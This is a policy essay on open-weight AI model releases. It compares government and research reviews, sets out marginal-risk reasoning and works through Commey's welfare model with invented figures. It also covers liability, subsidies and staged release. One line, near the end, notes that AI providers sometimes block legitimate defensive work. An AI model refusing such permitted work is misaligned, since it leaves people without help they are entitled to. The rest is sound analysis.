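Anthropic and OpenAI have much the same business model, so that alone can't explain why only one of them signed. Anthropic may have been more worried about the risks, or more willing to accept bad publicity, or it may have expected to lose more from open competitors. A better test of these explanations would be a decision that cost Anthropic a lot of money, such as delaying a profitable model because it had failed a safety test that nobody outside the company knew about.

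## Why the three kinds of argument are often made in separate debates

In the dispute of July 2026, people argued about public benefits, public dangers and company profits together. Longer studies of open weights usually leave out at least one of these subjects. There are several possible reasons, but we should first check how separate the three kinds of argument are.

### What five documents cover

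The table below compares five documents by different kinds of author. The US agency NTIA published its review in July 2024, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that mainly studies economic policy, wrote *AI Openness* (2025) as a guide for policymakers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a scientific assessment of AI risks. The framework by Tse and colleagues advises developers, and its co-author Z.AI publishes open-weight models. Osborne studied companies' commercial reasons for giving AI software to a foundation.

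| Document | Societal benefits | Societal risks | Corporate benefits | Does it compare them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA | Yes | Yes | Covers competition between firms, but has no section on what the releasing company gains | Compares benefits and risks in words, and finds the evidence too weak to settle whether to restrict models |
| OECD | Lists 11 | Lists six | No | Tells decision-makers to compare benefits and risks, but gives no verdict |
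| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | Yes, as its main subject | Outside its purpose | Says the benefits may outweigh the added risk |
| Tse and colleagues | Four groups | Misuse and accidents | No | Tells developers to weigh added risk against added benefit, but explains only how to assess the risk |
| Osborne | As background | Mentions concentrated power and unpaid work | Yes, as its main subject | No |

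Four of the five documents cover both societal benefits and societal risks, but corporate benefits are usually missing. The OECD lists 11 benefits, from training more AI specialists to running models without an internet connection, but none is a gain to the company that releases the model. Osborne's study, by contrast, examines companies' motives but doesn't assess misuse.

Five documents can't represent everything written about open weights. Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, for example, discussed all three subjects. Commey also includes the developer's profit in his model, though he ranks release policies by their value to society. But the table suggests that the main separation is between what a release does for society and what it does for the company.

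### How NTIA weighed benefits and risks

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told NTIA to review the benefits and risks of large models with public weights and recommend policies. NTIA's *Background* explains that the agency counted an effect, good or bad, only if it met three conditions:

1. The effect is larger when a model's weights are public than when they are private.
2. It is larger than the effect of other technology, such as search engines, or of AI models too small for the review.
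3. It comes from models that developers will release in future, beyond what existing open models already cause.

For example, a chatbot that helps a student revise for an exam doesn't meet the first condition if a hosted one would help just as much. A model that someone can fine-tune for a neglected language may meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third if an existing open model would work as well. NTIA considered the third condition most important for proposals to restrict releases, because restrictions can do little about models people have already downloaded.

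NTIA found it hard to say which effects met all three conditions. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they learn little about what the next release will add. Evidence that would justify restricting a model might therefore appear only after its release.

NTIA suggested watching the best closed models for earlier warning, since open ones would probably match them within months or years. Commenters disagreed about the delay. The Center for AI Policy estimated about 18 months. Stability AI, which publishes open models, pointed out that two such models had caught up with GPT-3.5 in eight to ten months. Meta thought no general estimate was possible, partly because the delay depends on developers' business models.

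NTIA could not conclude from the evidence either that restrictions were necessary or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict the open models then available. It also wanted officials to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it, and to keep the option of restricting some models later.

Someone who worries about irreversible harm could draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Proof of danger may come only after a release, so it might be safer to hold back the most capable models until researchers know more. NTIA's advice is easier to defend for the models of 2024, which were much weaker than today's. Holding those models back would also have made it harder to learn how large their benefits were.

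Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan went further than NTIA by encouraging companies to publish weights. By mid-October 2026, the government still hadn't banned open models from the commercial market. It has tested some of them, including Kimi K3, and those tests provide the sort of evidence NTIA wanted. But the testing framework of August 2026 exempted American open-weight models from review before release.

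NTIA's advice against restrictions has outlasted the order that led to it. But the report may not have persuaded the new administration, whose plan relied more on the argument about American influence.

### Different decisions and different units

A company decides whether to publish weights, a government decides whether to allow it, and a customer decides whether to use them, so each needs different information. NTIA wrote for a government, so it considered only benefits and risks that policy could plausibly change. Government officials have little reason to measure how much Llama helps Meta recruit engineers.

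This explains NTIA's choice better than it explains the other documents. Both the OECD and Tse and colleagues advise developers, who want to know what they would gain or lose by releasing weights. Yet the benefits that Tse and colleagues list all go to people other than the developer. They present Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice but don't discuss how the staging affected the company's income.

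Governments also need to understand corporate benefits to predict what companies will do. The research group EleutherAI told NTIA that the main obstacle to more capable open models was funding, which "can disappear at the whim of a handful of well-resourced individuals". A government that relies on free models for its schools should therefore care whether the developer has a commercial reason to keep publishing them.

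The debates may also be separate because people measure the effects in different units. Companies count revenue, safety researchers may estimate the probability of a disaster, and many supporters of open weights value the freedom to use a model without asking permission. NTIA thought that quantifying marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even if it could perfectly predict future models' performance.

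Different units can explain why reviews don't calculate a total. The OECD, for example, lists both wider market choice and fake sexual images of real people, which have no obvious common unit. But different units don't explain why reviews leave out corporate benefits. A developer's profit and a customer's savings are both amounts of money, yet they usually appear in different documents.

### Counting benefits in full and risks at the margin

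Even when a document covers both benefits and risks, it may compare them with different baselines. According to NTIA, commenters generally agreed that it should assess both marginal risks and marginal benefits. NTIA quotes 17 comments as examples, from organisations including Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. All 17 mention marginal risk, but none mentions marginal benefit.

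The quotations are short, and the full comments may treat benefits more carefully. But at least one quotation directly compares benefits and risks on different terms. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, wrote that the benefits of open models "substantially outweigh the marginal risks".

Suppose people get $100 million of value a year from a new open-weight model, but would have got $90 million of it from existing models. Criminals use the new model to cause $40 million of damage, of which $25 million would have happened anyway.

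| How someone counts (invented figures) | Benefit | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in full | $100 million | $40 million | Gain of $60 million |
| Benefit in full, harm at the margin | $100 million | $15 million | Gain of $85 million |
| Benefit at the margin, harm in full | $10 million | $40 million | Loss of $30 million |
| Both at the margin | $10 million | $15 million | Loss of $5 million |

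Only the last row gives the effect of the release, which leaves society $5 million worse off. A supporter who counts the benefit in full but only the added harm would think the release was a great success. A critic who makes the opposite mistake would overstate the loss sixfold.

People apply the idea mostly to risks, perhaps because Kapoor and colleagues designed their six steps to assess misuse and not benefits.

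Later documents often have the same imbalance. Tse and colleagues explain how to compare a model's dangerous abilities with those of existing tools, but list its benefits without a similar comparison. The American policy report *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) recommends that officials reduce the "marginal risks" of open models, but calls their good effects simply "societal benefits".

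The OECD defines both marginal benefits and marginal risks, but its example of a benefit uses a questionable baseline. It says that if an open-weight model makes people more productive at creating content than traditional methods do, this supports open release. A hosted model might make them equally productive, though, and then the gain would be a reason to use AI but not a reason to publish the weights.

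Comparing each release only with existing models can also hide how small increases in risk add up, which the OECD calls the "boiling frog" effect. The same comparison also lowers the estimated benefits. If a twentieth capable open model adds little danger because 19 others are available, it probably adds little benefit for the same reason. To be fair, a developer who counts the other 19 models when assessing the danger has to count them when assessing the benefit too.

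Documents use different baselines, so we often can't subtract a risk described in one from a benefit described in another. NTIA's three conditions avoid this problem because they apply equally to benefits and risks. Different baselines don't explain, however, why authors leave out corporate benefits.

### Private plans and public arguments

Companies don't publish everything about their plans. Osborne writes that the commercial incentives for "democratising" AI are "often obscured from public view". The research centre CSET told NTIA that the best way to find out when open models would match closed ones might be to ask the developers, but warned that developers might not have "the will or obligation" to answer.

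Companies' general motives are much less secret than their figures, such as how many paying customers they expect to lose. Meta's leaders have described their motives in public, and OpenAI listed several in its comment to the US government. Outsiders usually can't see the figures, so corporate benefits are hard to measure, but a reviewer can still list them.

Companies also have good reason to talk about the public when they address governments. Officials are supposed to serve the public, so a company won't persuade them by saying a policy would raise its profits. The industry's open letter of July 2026, for instance, didn't discuss what its signers would earn. Companies tell investors more about the business. When Zuckerberg told investors in 2025 that sharing very large models might mainly help competitors, he was discussing a disadvantage to Meta that would matter little to a regulator.

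This affects reviews, which are based partly on what companies say. NTIA drew on public comments, and the OECD received input from a business group, trade unions and civil society. If companies describe mainly public benefits, a review based on their comments will probably do the same. OpenAI's comment shows that companies don't always do this, and reviewers can also read what companies tell investors.

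The habit of arguing in public terms may also explain the gap in the framework by Tse and colleagues. Regulators and competitors can read the framework as well as developers, so Z.AI had little to gain by explaining in it how open models help its business. The advice can still be sincere, since developers who follow it must suspend a release when a model crosses certain limits, which could cost Z.AI money.

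### Separate research fields

Researchers who study companies' motives often come from different fields than those who study misuse. Osborne draws mainly on more than 20 years of research into open-source software to explain why companies release AI software, whereas misuse researchers examine what a model enables an attacker to do.

Commey found a similar gap in two studies of the economics of open AI, neither of which compares how a release affects the security of different groups. One treats openness as a choice companies make within a supply chain, and the other examines how firms come to depend on whoever controls computing power.

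But researchers in these fields do use each other's work. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 study of alternatives to release, drafted an early version of the OECD's guide, and Osborne uses her analysis of what "democratising AI" means. The OECD cites economic research on AI as well as Shevlane and Dafoe's work on attack and defence. It therefore knew about more than one field but still left the economic effects of developing and using open models largely to future research.

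The separation between fields probably does more to explain why the three kinds of argument are made separately in specialised papers, such as Osborne's, than in broad government reviews. For those reviews, the intended reader and the way companies present their case seem more important.

### One argument about several decisions

People may also group too much together. They often argue for or against "openness" as if it were a single decision, when companies and governments have to make many different ones.

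Tse and colleagues come close to this view when they say developers should often ask how to release a model instead of whether to. Someone who supports open research might prefer limited access for a dangerous model and immediate publication for a harmless one.

Common terms such as "open" can hide such differences. In May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of seven large advanced economies, warned that unclear descriptions of open AI were reducing its benefits. They proposed four categories:

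- **Open source AI with open data** includes the weights, code and all the training data under an open-source licence.
- **Open source AI** may leave out training data that the developer can't legally or technically share, but the developer must describe it.
- **Open weights AI** includes the weights and the code needed to run the model, under an open-source licence.
- **Weights available AI** includes the same parts, but the licence restricts how people can use them.

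Kimi K3 would probably belong in the last category because of its conditions for larger companies. So an argument that depends on inspecting training data doesn't support K3's release, even though many people call both kinds of model "open".

Even when a debate keeps the three kinds of argument separate, it can confuse decisions about different models. Suppose an industry group opposes safety tests for the most capable models on the grounds that a small open model helps farmers get advice in their own language. The group is using a benefit of releasing the small model to argue about releasing the most capable ones. If it also doesn't mention what its members would earn without the tests, it has left out corporate benefits too.

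Treating openness as one decision can make corporate benefits easier to overlook. When the question is whether openness is good for the world, no particular company's decision is being discussed, so corporate profits seem irrelevant. But if we ask whether Z.AI should publish a new model now or after three more months of tests, we also need to know how much the delay would hurt Z.AI's business, because that affects whether the company will wait voluntarily or a government would have to require it.

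### What a review of benefits alone can miss

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and asked the OECD for a paper on the economic and strategic advantages of openness. The resulting paper, *Benefits of AI openness*, considers economic growth, innovation and national AI industries. Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* reports that the OECD left the risks to future research.

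According to Digital Watch, the OECD found that economic growth and open-source AI activity were positively related across 33 countries. The OECD measured this activity by contributions to GitHub, a website where programmers share code, which is only a rough measure of openness. The relationship also doesn't show that openness caused the growth, because a country with a growing technology industry may have more programmers who contribute to GitHub.

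The ministers then cited the OECD's paper in their May statement. The G7 acknowledged that AI could have harmful uses and security weaknesses, but said future work would be needed on the risks. It described these as risks of AI that is "not fully open", although criminals can download and alter a fully open model just as easily.

A government that reads only about benefits could support the wrong release. Suppose a minister can fund one developer to publish a model. A translation model would add $80 million of value for users and cause no harm. A programming model would add $120 million but also help criminals cause $60 million of extra damage, leaving a net benefit of only $60 million.

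If the minister considers only benefits, the programming model looks better by $40 million. Subtracting the damage leaves the programming model worth $60 million to society, which is $20 million less than the translation model. The minister should also ask whether the translation model's developer expects to profit from publishing it. If so, the company might release the model anyway, and the $50 million would only change who paid for it.

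## Weighing the three together in one calculation

The minister in the last example needed to know what each release was worth to the public and what the company would do without public money. Commey's July 2026 preprint, since revised, combines these in one mathematical model, with one formula for the company and another for society.

### The two formulas

The company chooses the release policy with the highest value of U:

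**U = π − χJ**

- **π** (pi) is the company's profit under that policy.
- **J** is the total harm under that policy, now and in future.
- **χ** (chi) is the share of the harm that the company itself bears, for example through lawsuits. It is 0 if the company bears none of the harm and 1 if it bears all of it.

Society should choose the policy with the highest value of W:

**W = b/ρ − J − I**

- **b** is the benefit to society per year.
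- **ρ** (rho) is the discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit or harm counts the later it comes. Dividing a steady yearly benefit by ρ gives its total value today.
- **J** is the same harm as in the company's formula, but society counts all of it.
- **I** is a one-time expected loss from irreversibility, such as damage that the developer could have stopped if it could still withdraw the model.

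The harm J has two parts. The first depends on how far skilled attackers' abilities exceed defenders'. The second is casual misuse by people who cause harm only because the model makes it easy.

Commey sets the discount rate ρ at 0.35, so a benefit of 35 a year is worth 100 today. At that rate, harm ten years from now counts only 3% as much as harm today. The calculation therefore gives almost no weight to the long-term danger of a pathogen recipe that stays useful for decades, unless the analyst includes it in I.

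### Two invented cases

The table applies the formulas to two invented models. The benefits are already totals over time, the company bears a tenth of the harm (χ = 0.1), and I is zero.

| Choice | Profit | Harm | Benefit | Result for the company | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the first model | 100 | 200 | 120 | 80 | −80 |
| Withhold the first model | 60 | 50 | 30 | 55 | −20 |
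| Release the second model | 20 | 60 | 200 | 14 | 140 |
| Withhold the second model | 100 | 50 | 80 | 95 | 30 |

If the company releases the first model, it earns 100 and bears 20 of the 200 in harm, which leaves it with 80. It would have only 55 if it withheld the model, so it releases it. Society as a whole bears all 200 in harm and would lose 60 less if the company withheld the model.

With the second model, the company gets 95 by withholding and 14 by releasing, so it withholds, although society would have been 110 better off with the release.

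According to Commey, a company may release too much in order to sell complements, or withhold too much in order to keep charging for access. He therefore calls the company's ranking of policies "a poor proxy for the social one".

#### How to count profit

Commey's formula for society has no separate term for profit. Whether an analyst should add one depends on what the benefit figure already includes.

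Suppose a customer values a service at $100 and pays $70 for it, and the company spends $40 to supply it. The customer gains $30 and the company gains $30, so society gains $60. Subtracting the $40 cost from the customer's $100 value gives the same $60, which already includes the company's profit. An analyst who counts only the customer's $30 gain still has to add the company's $30.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) also includes the developer's gains in social welfare. Prices cancel out in the model because they are transfers.

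If the benefits in the table go only to people outside the company, the full sum has to include profit:

| Choice | Society's result without profit | Society's result with profit |
|---|---|---|
| Release the first model | −80 | 20 |
| Withhold the first model | −20 | 40 |
| Release the second model | 140 | 160 |
| Withhold the second model | 30 | 130 |

It is still better for society to withhold the first model and release the second, but by much smaller margins. A higher profit could change the answer for the first model. If releasing it earned 130 instead of 100, the full sum would be 50 and release would be better.

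An analyst should also subtract any profit that rivals lose to the company, but not the company's share of the harm, because J already includes it.

### Whom withholding delays

Developers often withhold a model to give defenders time to prepare. Commey points out that this works only if withholding delays attackers more than defenders. A criminal group might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a similar foreign model, while a small water company may have none of these options.

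In his model, each group finds a substitute at a random time, at a rate of **λ** (lambda) per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. His baseline rates are 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. Withholding the weights gives attackers an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders, as they do at these rates, because they tend to get a capable model first.

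This doesn't prove that release is better. Release adds most to a group that would otherwise have no substitute, but it also adds more to a group that can use the model better. Commey multiplies the chance that a group still lacks a substitute after t years, e^(−λt), by q, the model's usefulness to that group. The table gives the results after one year. The first row follows from his baseline inputs, and the other two are his own examples.

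| Situation | Rates (attackers, defenders) | Usefulness (attackers, defenders) | Ability added for attackers | Ability added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.95, 0.70 | 1.10, 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2, 1.5 | 1, 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers find substitutes faster but gain more from the model | 2, 0.5 | 5, 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The last row shows that release can favour attackers even when withholding does too. Attackers find a substitute in six months on average and defenders in two years, so withholding delays defenders more. After a year, 86% of attackers would have a substitute anyway, but the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders, so release still adds more to attackers' abilities.

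#### When attackers' speed tips the balance

All else equal, release becomes more attractive as attackers find substitutes faster, because withholding the weights then prevents less harm. The simplest version of Commey's model can have a tipping point.

Suppose release would leave society 1.4 units worse off than withholding if attackers could never find a substitute, but 0.6 units better off if they already had one. With Commey's discount rate, release becomes better once attackers' average wait for a substitute falls below about 15 months. But if release causes enough casual misuse or irreversible damage, withholding is better even when skilled attackers already have a similar model.

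#### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders before releasing it more widely. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study this choice and finds that giving attackers and defenders the same model at once can keep defenders from ever getting ahead, while early access gives defenders a protective lead. The developer has to weigh that protection against the downsides of delaying the release.

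Commey adds that attackers may find a substitute during the head start. In one of his examples, defenders need two years on average to put protection in place, while attackers need three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start gives defenders only an 11% chance of finishing in time. Even an unlimited one would hardly improve that chance, because attackers would usually find a substitute first. A head start is therefore most useful when no comparable model exists and defenders can act quickly.

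### Comparing four release policies

Commey compares four policies:

- **Controlled access.** The developer keeps the weights and decides who can use the model.
- **Defender-first window.** Selected defenders get early access, and the developer later publishes the weights with safeguards.
- **Safeguarded open weights.** The developer publishes the weights immediately, with safeguards that skilled users can remove.
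- **Minimally restricted open weights.** The developer publishes the weights immediately, with few safeguards.

The totals below are Commey's baseline results, and the other columns follow from his formulas and inputs. The units have no real-world meaning.

| Policy | Benefits | Harm | Irreversible loss and cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | 0.75 | 1.44 | 0.38 | −1.067 |
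| Safeguarded open weights | 0.97 | 1.70 | 0.38 | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | 0.23 | 1.69 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 1.14 | 2.58 | 0.52 | −1.955 |

The totals are useful only for comparing policies. They include harm from attacks that would happen anyway, so a negative total doesn't mean that society would be better off without the model.

The defender-first window comes out slightly ahead with a head start of 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

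Minimally restricted release ranks last mainly because of casual misuse. Commey assumes that default safeguards deter 62% of such misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. Under these assumptions, safeguards are worth having even though skilled attackers can remove them.

In Commey's baseline, safeguarded open weights and controlled access cause almost the same harm, so safeguarded open weights score higher mainly because he assumes they bring a larger benefit. If that extra benefit were half as large, controlled access would score slightly higher. Commey didn't estimate the benefit from data, so his baseline can't show which policy is better.

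#### Testing other inputs

Commey also varied 13 of the inputs, including how fast attackers find substitutes and how much casual misuse a release causes. He chose 2,048 combinations spread across the ranges he considered and found the best policy for each:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
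| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges to illustrate different possibilities, so these figures are not probabilities, and safeguarded open weights don't have a 43.6% chance of being the best policy for a real model. If the ranges included more cases of severe misuse, controlled access would come out best more often.

The choice of ranges made a large difference. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey used narrower ranges and 32.3% when he used wider ones, close to the 33.4% in which safeguarded open weights were best. Minimally restricted weights were best in 0.5% of combinations with the narrower ranges and 10.6% with the wider ones.

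The result also depended on individual inputs. In the main test, controlled access came out best in 2.5% of combinations when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter. When Commey raised the benefits of release from the lowest quarter of their range to the highest, controlled access's share fell from 31.5% to 6.5%.

Even in the wider test, Commey kept the discount rate at 0.35 and almost always assumed that more open policies bring larger benefits. He also didn't separately model some risks of hosted access, such as the provider surveilling users or suddenly withdrawing access.

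Evidence on the inputs is scarce. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, but that gap doesn't show how long a particular criminal group or hospital needs to obtain and use a model. Commey lists six quantities that researchers still need to measure. One is how many people would misuse a model only if it were public and easy to use. Another is how often providers block legitimate defensive work, as they did when Hugging Face tried to investigate its break-in.

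His published code lets others repeat the calculations with better figures. The results are most useful for finding which assumptions matter, and they are weak evidence for any particular policy.

### Objections to using a single scale

#### Catastrophes may need special treatment

In a calculation like Commey's, many small benefits can outweigh a small chance of disaster. Suppose releasing a model would save 150 lives through better medical care but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 100, which is fewer than the lives saved, so the calculation supports release.

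Someone could still reasonably oppose it. Society can recover more easily from many separate accidents than from one disaster that overwhelms its hospitals and government. An analyst could account for this by giving catastrophic deaths more weight, but people would disagree about how much. The probability is also a guess. If it were 1 in 2,000, the expected number of deaths would be 500.

#### Freedom may not be just another benefit

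Bernardi and colleagues suggest measuring the effects of harmful AI use in lives lost, economic opportunities lost or damage to national security. These are hard to convert into one unit, and freedom may be even harder to include.

Some people think the government needs a very strong reason to stop anyone from publishing weights, just as it would for a book. They might agree that society would be better off if the company withheld the first hypothetical model, but still oppose a law that forced it to. We can use the calculation to compare the results of release and withholding, but not to determine who has the right to decide.

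An analyst can still clarify the trade-off without assigning a value to freedom. In the first case, withholding is better for society by 60, before counting profit. Release would be better only if the freedom it protects were worth more than 60, which is half of release's other benefits. Readers can then judge whether that seems plausible.

#### The numbers may be guesses

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones, or how well safeguards for them will work. A precise total of benefits and risks can hide this uncertainty.

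But people who refuse to calculate also have to make assumptions about these risks when they support or oppose a release. A calculation at least shows others which assumptions affect the answer. The first case assumes a harm of 200, but release would be better for society if the harm were below 140. Researchers would therefore only need to know whether the harm was likely to be above or below 140.

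The harm also depends on how well society prepares. Bernardi and colleagues recommend defences that make misuse harder, stop it from succeeding or help people recover. For example, a company can train its staff to recognise fraudulent emails. Suppose such measures reduced the first model's harm to 100 if it is released and 40 if it is withheld. Society's result would then be 20 with release and −10 without, so release would become the better choice.

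#### A good total can hide who loses

Guerreiro and colleagues measure only the total because, in their model, the government can redistribute the gains however it likes through payments. In practice, people who are harmed often receive no compensation, so the total should be accompanied by a separate analysis of who gains and who loses, of the kind HM Treasury requires.

### Bringing the company's choice closer to society's

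#### Making the company pay for harm

The company releases the first hypothetical model because it bears only a tenth of the harm. If its share of the harm were above about 27%, it would make more by withholding the weights. Governments could raise that share by making developers liable for damage.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a developer makes the best choice for society if it has to pay for all the harm it causes others and agrees with society about the risks. But they assume developers are often more optimistic than everyone else. Suppose the company is fully liable but expects only 50 of harm from releasing the first model and 20 from withholding it. It then expects to gain 50 from release and 40 from withholding, so it still releases the model.

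There are practical problems too. If a release causes $50 billion of damage and the developer has $5 billion, the developer can pay for at most a tenth of it. Insurance may not help, since Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from companies' policies. Victims may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used, especially if the attacker ran it privately.

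*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) adds that liability applies only after harm has occurred. The threat of a lawsuit can still make a company more careful beforehand, but compensation is of little use after a catastrophe. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that people tend to sue whoever has the most money, who may not be the most to blame. It also predicts that judges and juries without special expertise would write the first safety standards.

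Lawmakers can divide liability among several companies. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to commercially supplied software even if the supplier wasn't careless. A business that substantially modifies a product counts as a manufacturer, so one that sells a fine-tuned open model could be liable for defects. Gomes also cites a proposal to protect developers of lower-risk models from some lawsuits. That protection could encourage useful releases like the second invented model, if officials can tell which models are low-risk.

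#### Paying for or requiring release

Making the company liable for all the harm would not lead it to release the second model, because it would get 50 from withholding and −40 from release. It withholds because most of the benefits of release go to other people.

A government could offer the company a little over 81 to publish the weights, enough to cover its loss. The public would still be about 30 better off after paying. But officials would need to know the company's expected profit, and the company would have a reason to exaggerate it.

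The government could instead require release, but this could leave society worse off. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a developer whose customer builds an app with its model. The developer may charge a low fee at first, because the customer gains experience with the model and is then less likely to switch to a rival. If the law requires full openness, switching becomes easier and the developer may give up on keeping the customer. It then charges a high fee from the start, which can reduce use so much that society is worse off. This problem can disappear if the customer's experience is also useful with the rival's model.

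Subsidies can have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues show that when a government subsidizes the use of a model, its developer may raise the fee by more than the subsidy and become less open. But a small subsidy can benefit the developers, the customer and the public, so the result depends on the market.

The model doesn't include misuse, and it covers openness about documentation and tools as well as weights. It can't show whether a particular release is safe. But it shows that an analyst can't assume prices and benefits will stay the same when the rules change.

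#### Setting limits and testing before release

Safety thresholds avoid some of the problems of adding benefits and risks into a single total. The framework by Tse and colleagues uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warning signs that call for stronger safety measures. They recommend acting at lower levels of dangerous capability for open models than for closed ones.

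With a red line, a developer can't justify a serious risk of a pandemic by pointing to cheaper tutoring apps, so red lines are better suited to catastrophes than an ordinary sum is. However, they give little guidance about models below the line. If neither invented model crossed it, the company would still release the first and withhold the second.

Commey also objects that two equally capable models may need different policies, because attackers may find it easier to replace one than the other. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) similarly finds that applying the same regulation to every sector of the economy can help when companies don't bear all the damage, but generally isn't enough to produce the best result.

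Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator should first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator would approve or withdraw the product. The regulator would not have to find out what the company really believes about the risks.

For open weights, the trial would have to use hosted access, because nobody can withdraw a published model. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends starting with hosted access and releasing the weights only if no substantial harm appears over a sufficient period. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly recommends that developers prepare plans for staged release as models become more capable.

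A hosted trial wouldn't replace testing an altered model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so developers would need to do both before publishing the weights.

### Reporting each effect separately

Commey recommends that decision-makers separately assess the security benefits, the benefits of wider access, the company's gains and the harm to others, instead of relying on a single total. A reader could then see whether a policy looks good because it protects people or because it makes the company richer.

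He also lists what different decision-makers should find out and what they can do:

| Who decides | Main evidence to collect | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | What substitutes attackers and defenders have, what the model can do after harmful fine-tuning, and how many new people could misuse it | Host the model, give selected users early access, publish the weights with safeguards, or withhold them |
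| Cloud or API provider | How often banned users return, and how often safeguards block legitimate emergency work | Check identities, monitor use, limit requests, or give emergency responders special access |
| Business using AI | Total cost, privacy needs, and the risk that a provider changes its model | Use a hosted model, run an open one, or combine them |
| Security experts and software maintainers | How long it takes to test and install fixes, and how many programs have someone to maintain them | Choose who gets early access, share tests, or fund repairs |
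| Regulator or standards body | What models are available worldwide, what incidents have occurred, and whether rules work across borders | Require tests or reports, set limits, or change liability rules |

With a separate report, someone still has to judge whether the benefits justify the harm, but people with different values can use the same report. One reader might reject any release with a serious risk of catastrophe, while another might add up all the effects. They can disagree about the release without also having to argue about what the developer found.

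Separate figures can still be wrong, and a developer may choose estimates that favour its own plans. Commey therefore asks developers to give the evidence for each estimate, the period it covers and what would make them reconsider. Reasons to reconsider include a new foreign model, a sharp fall in running costs, and defenders failing to install promised protections. For example, a developer that withheld a model because attackers had nothing similar would need to review that decision after Moonshot published Kimi K3.
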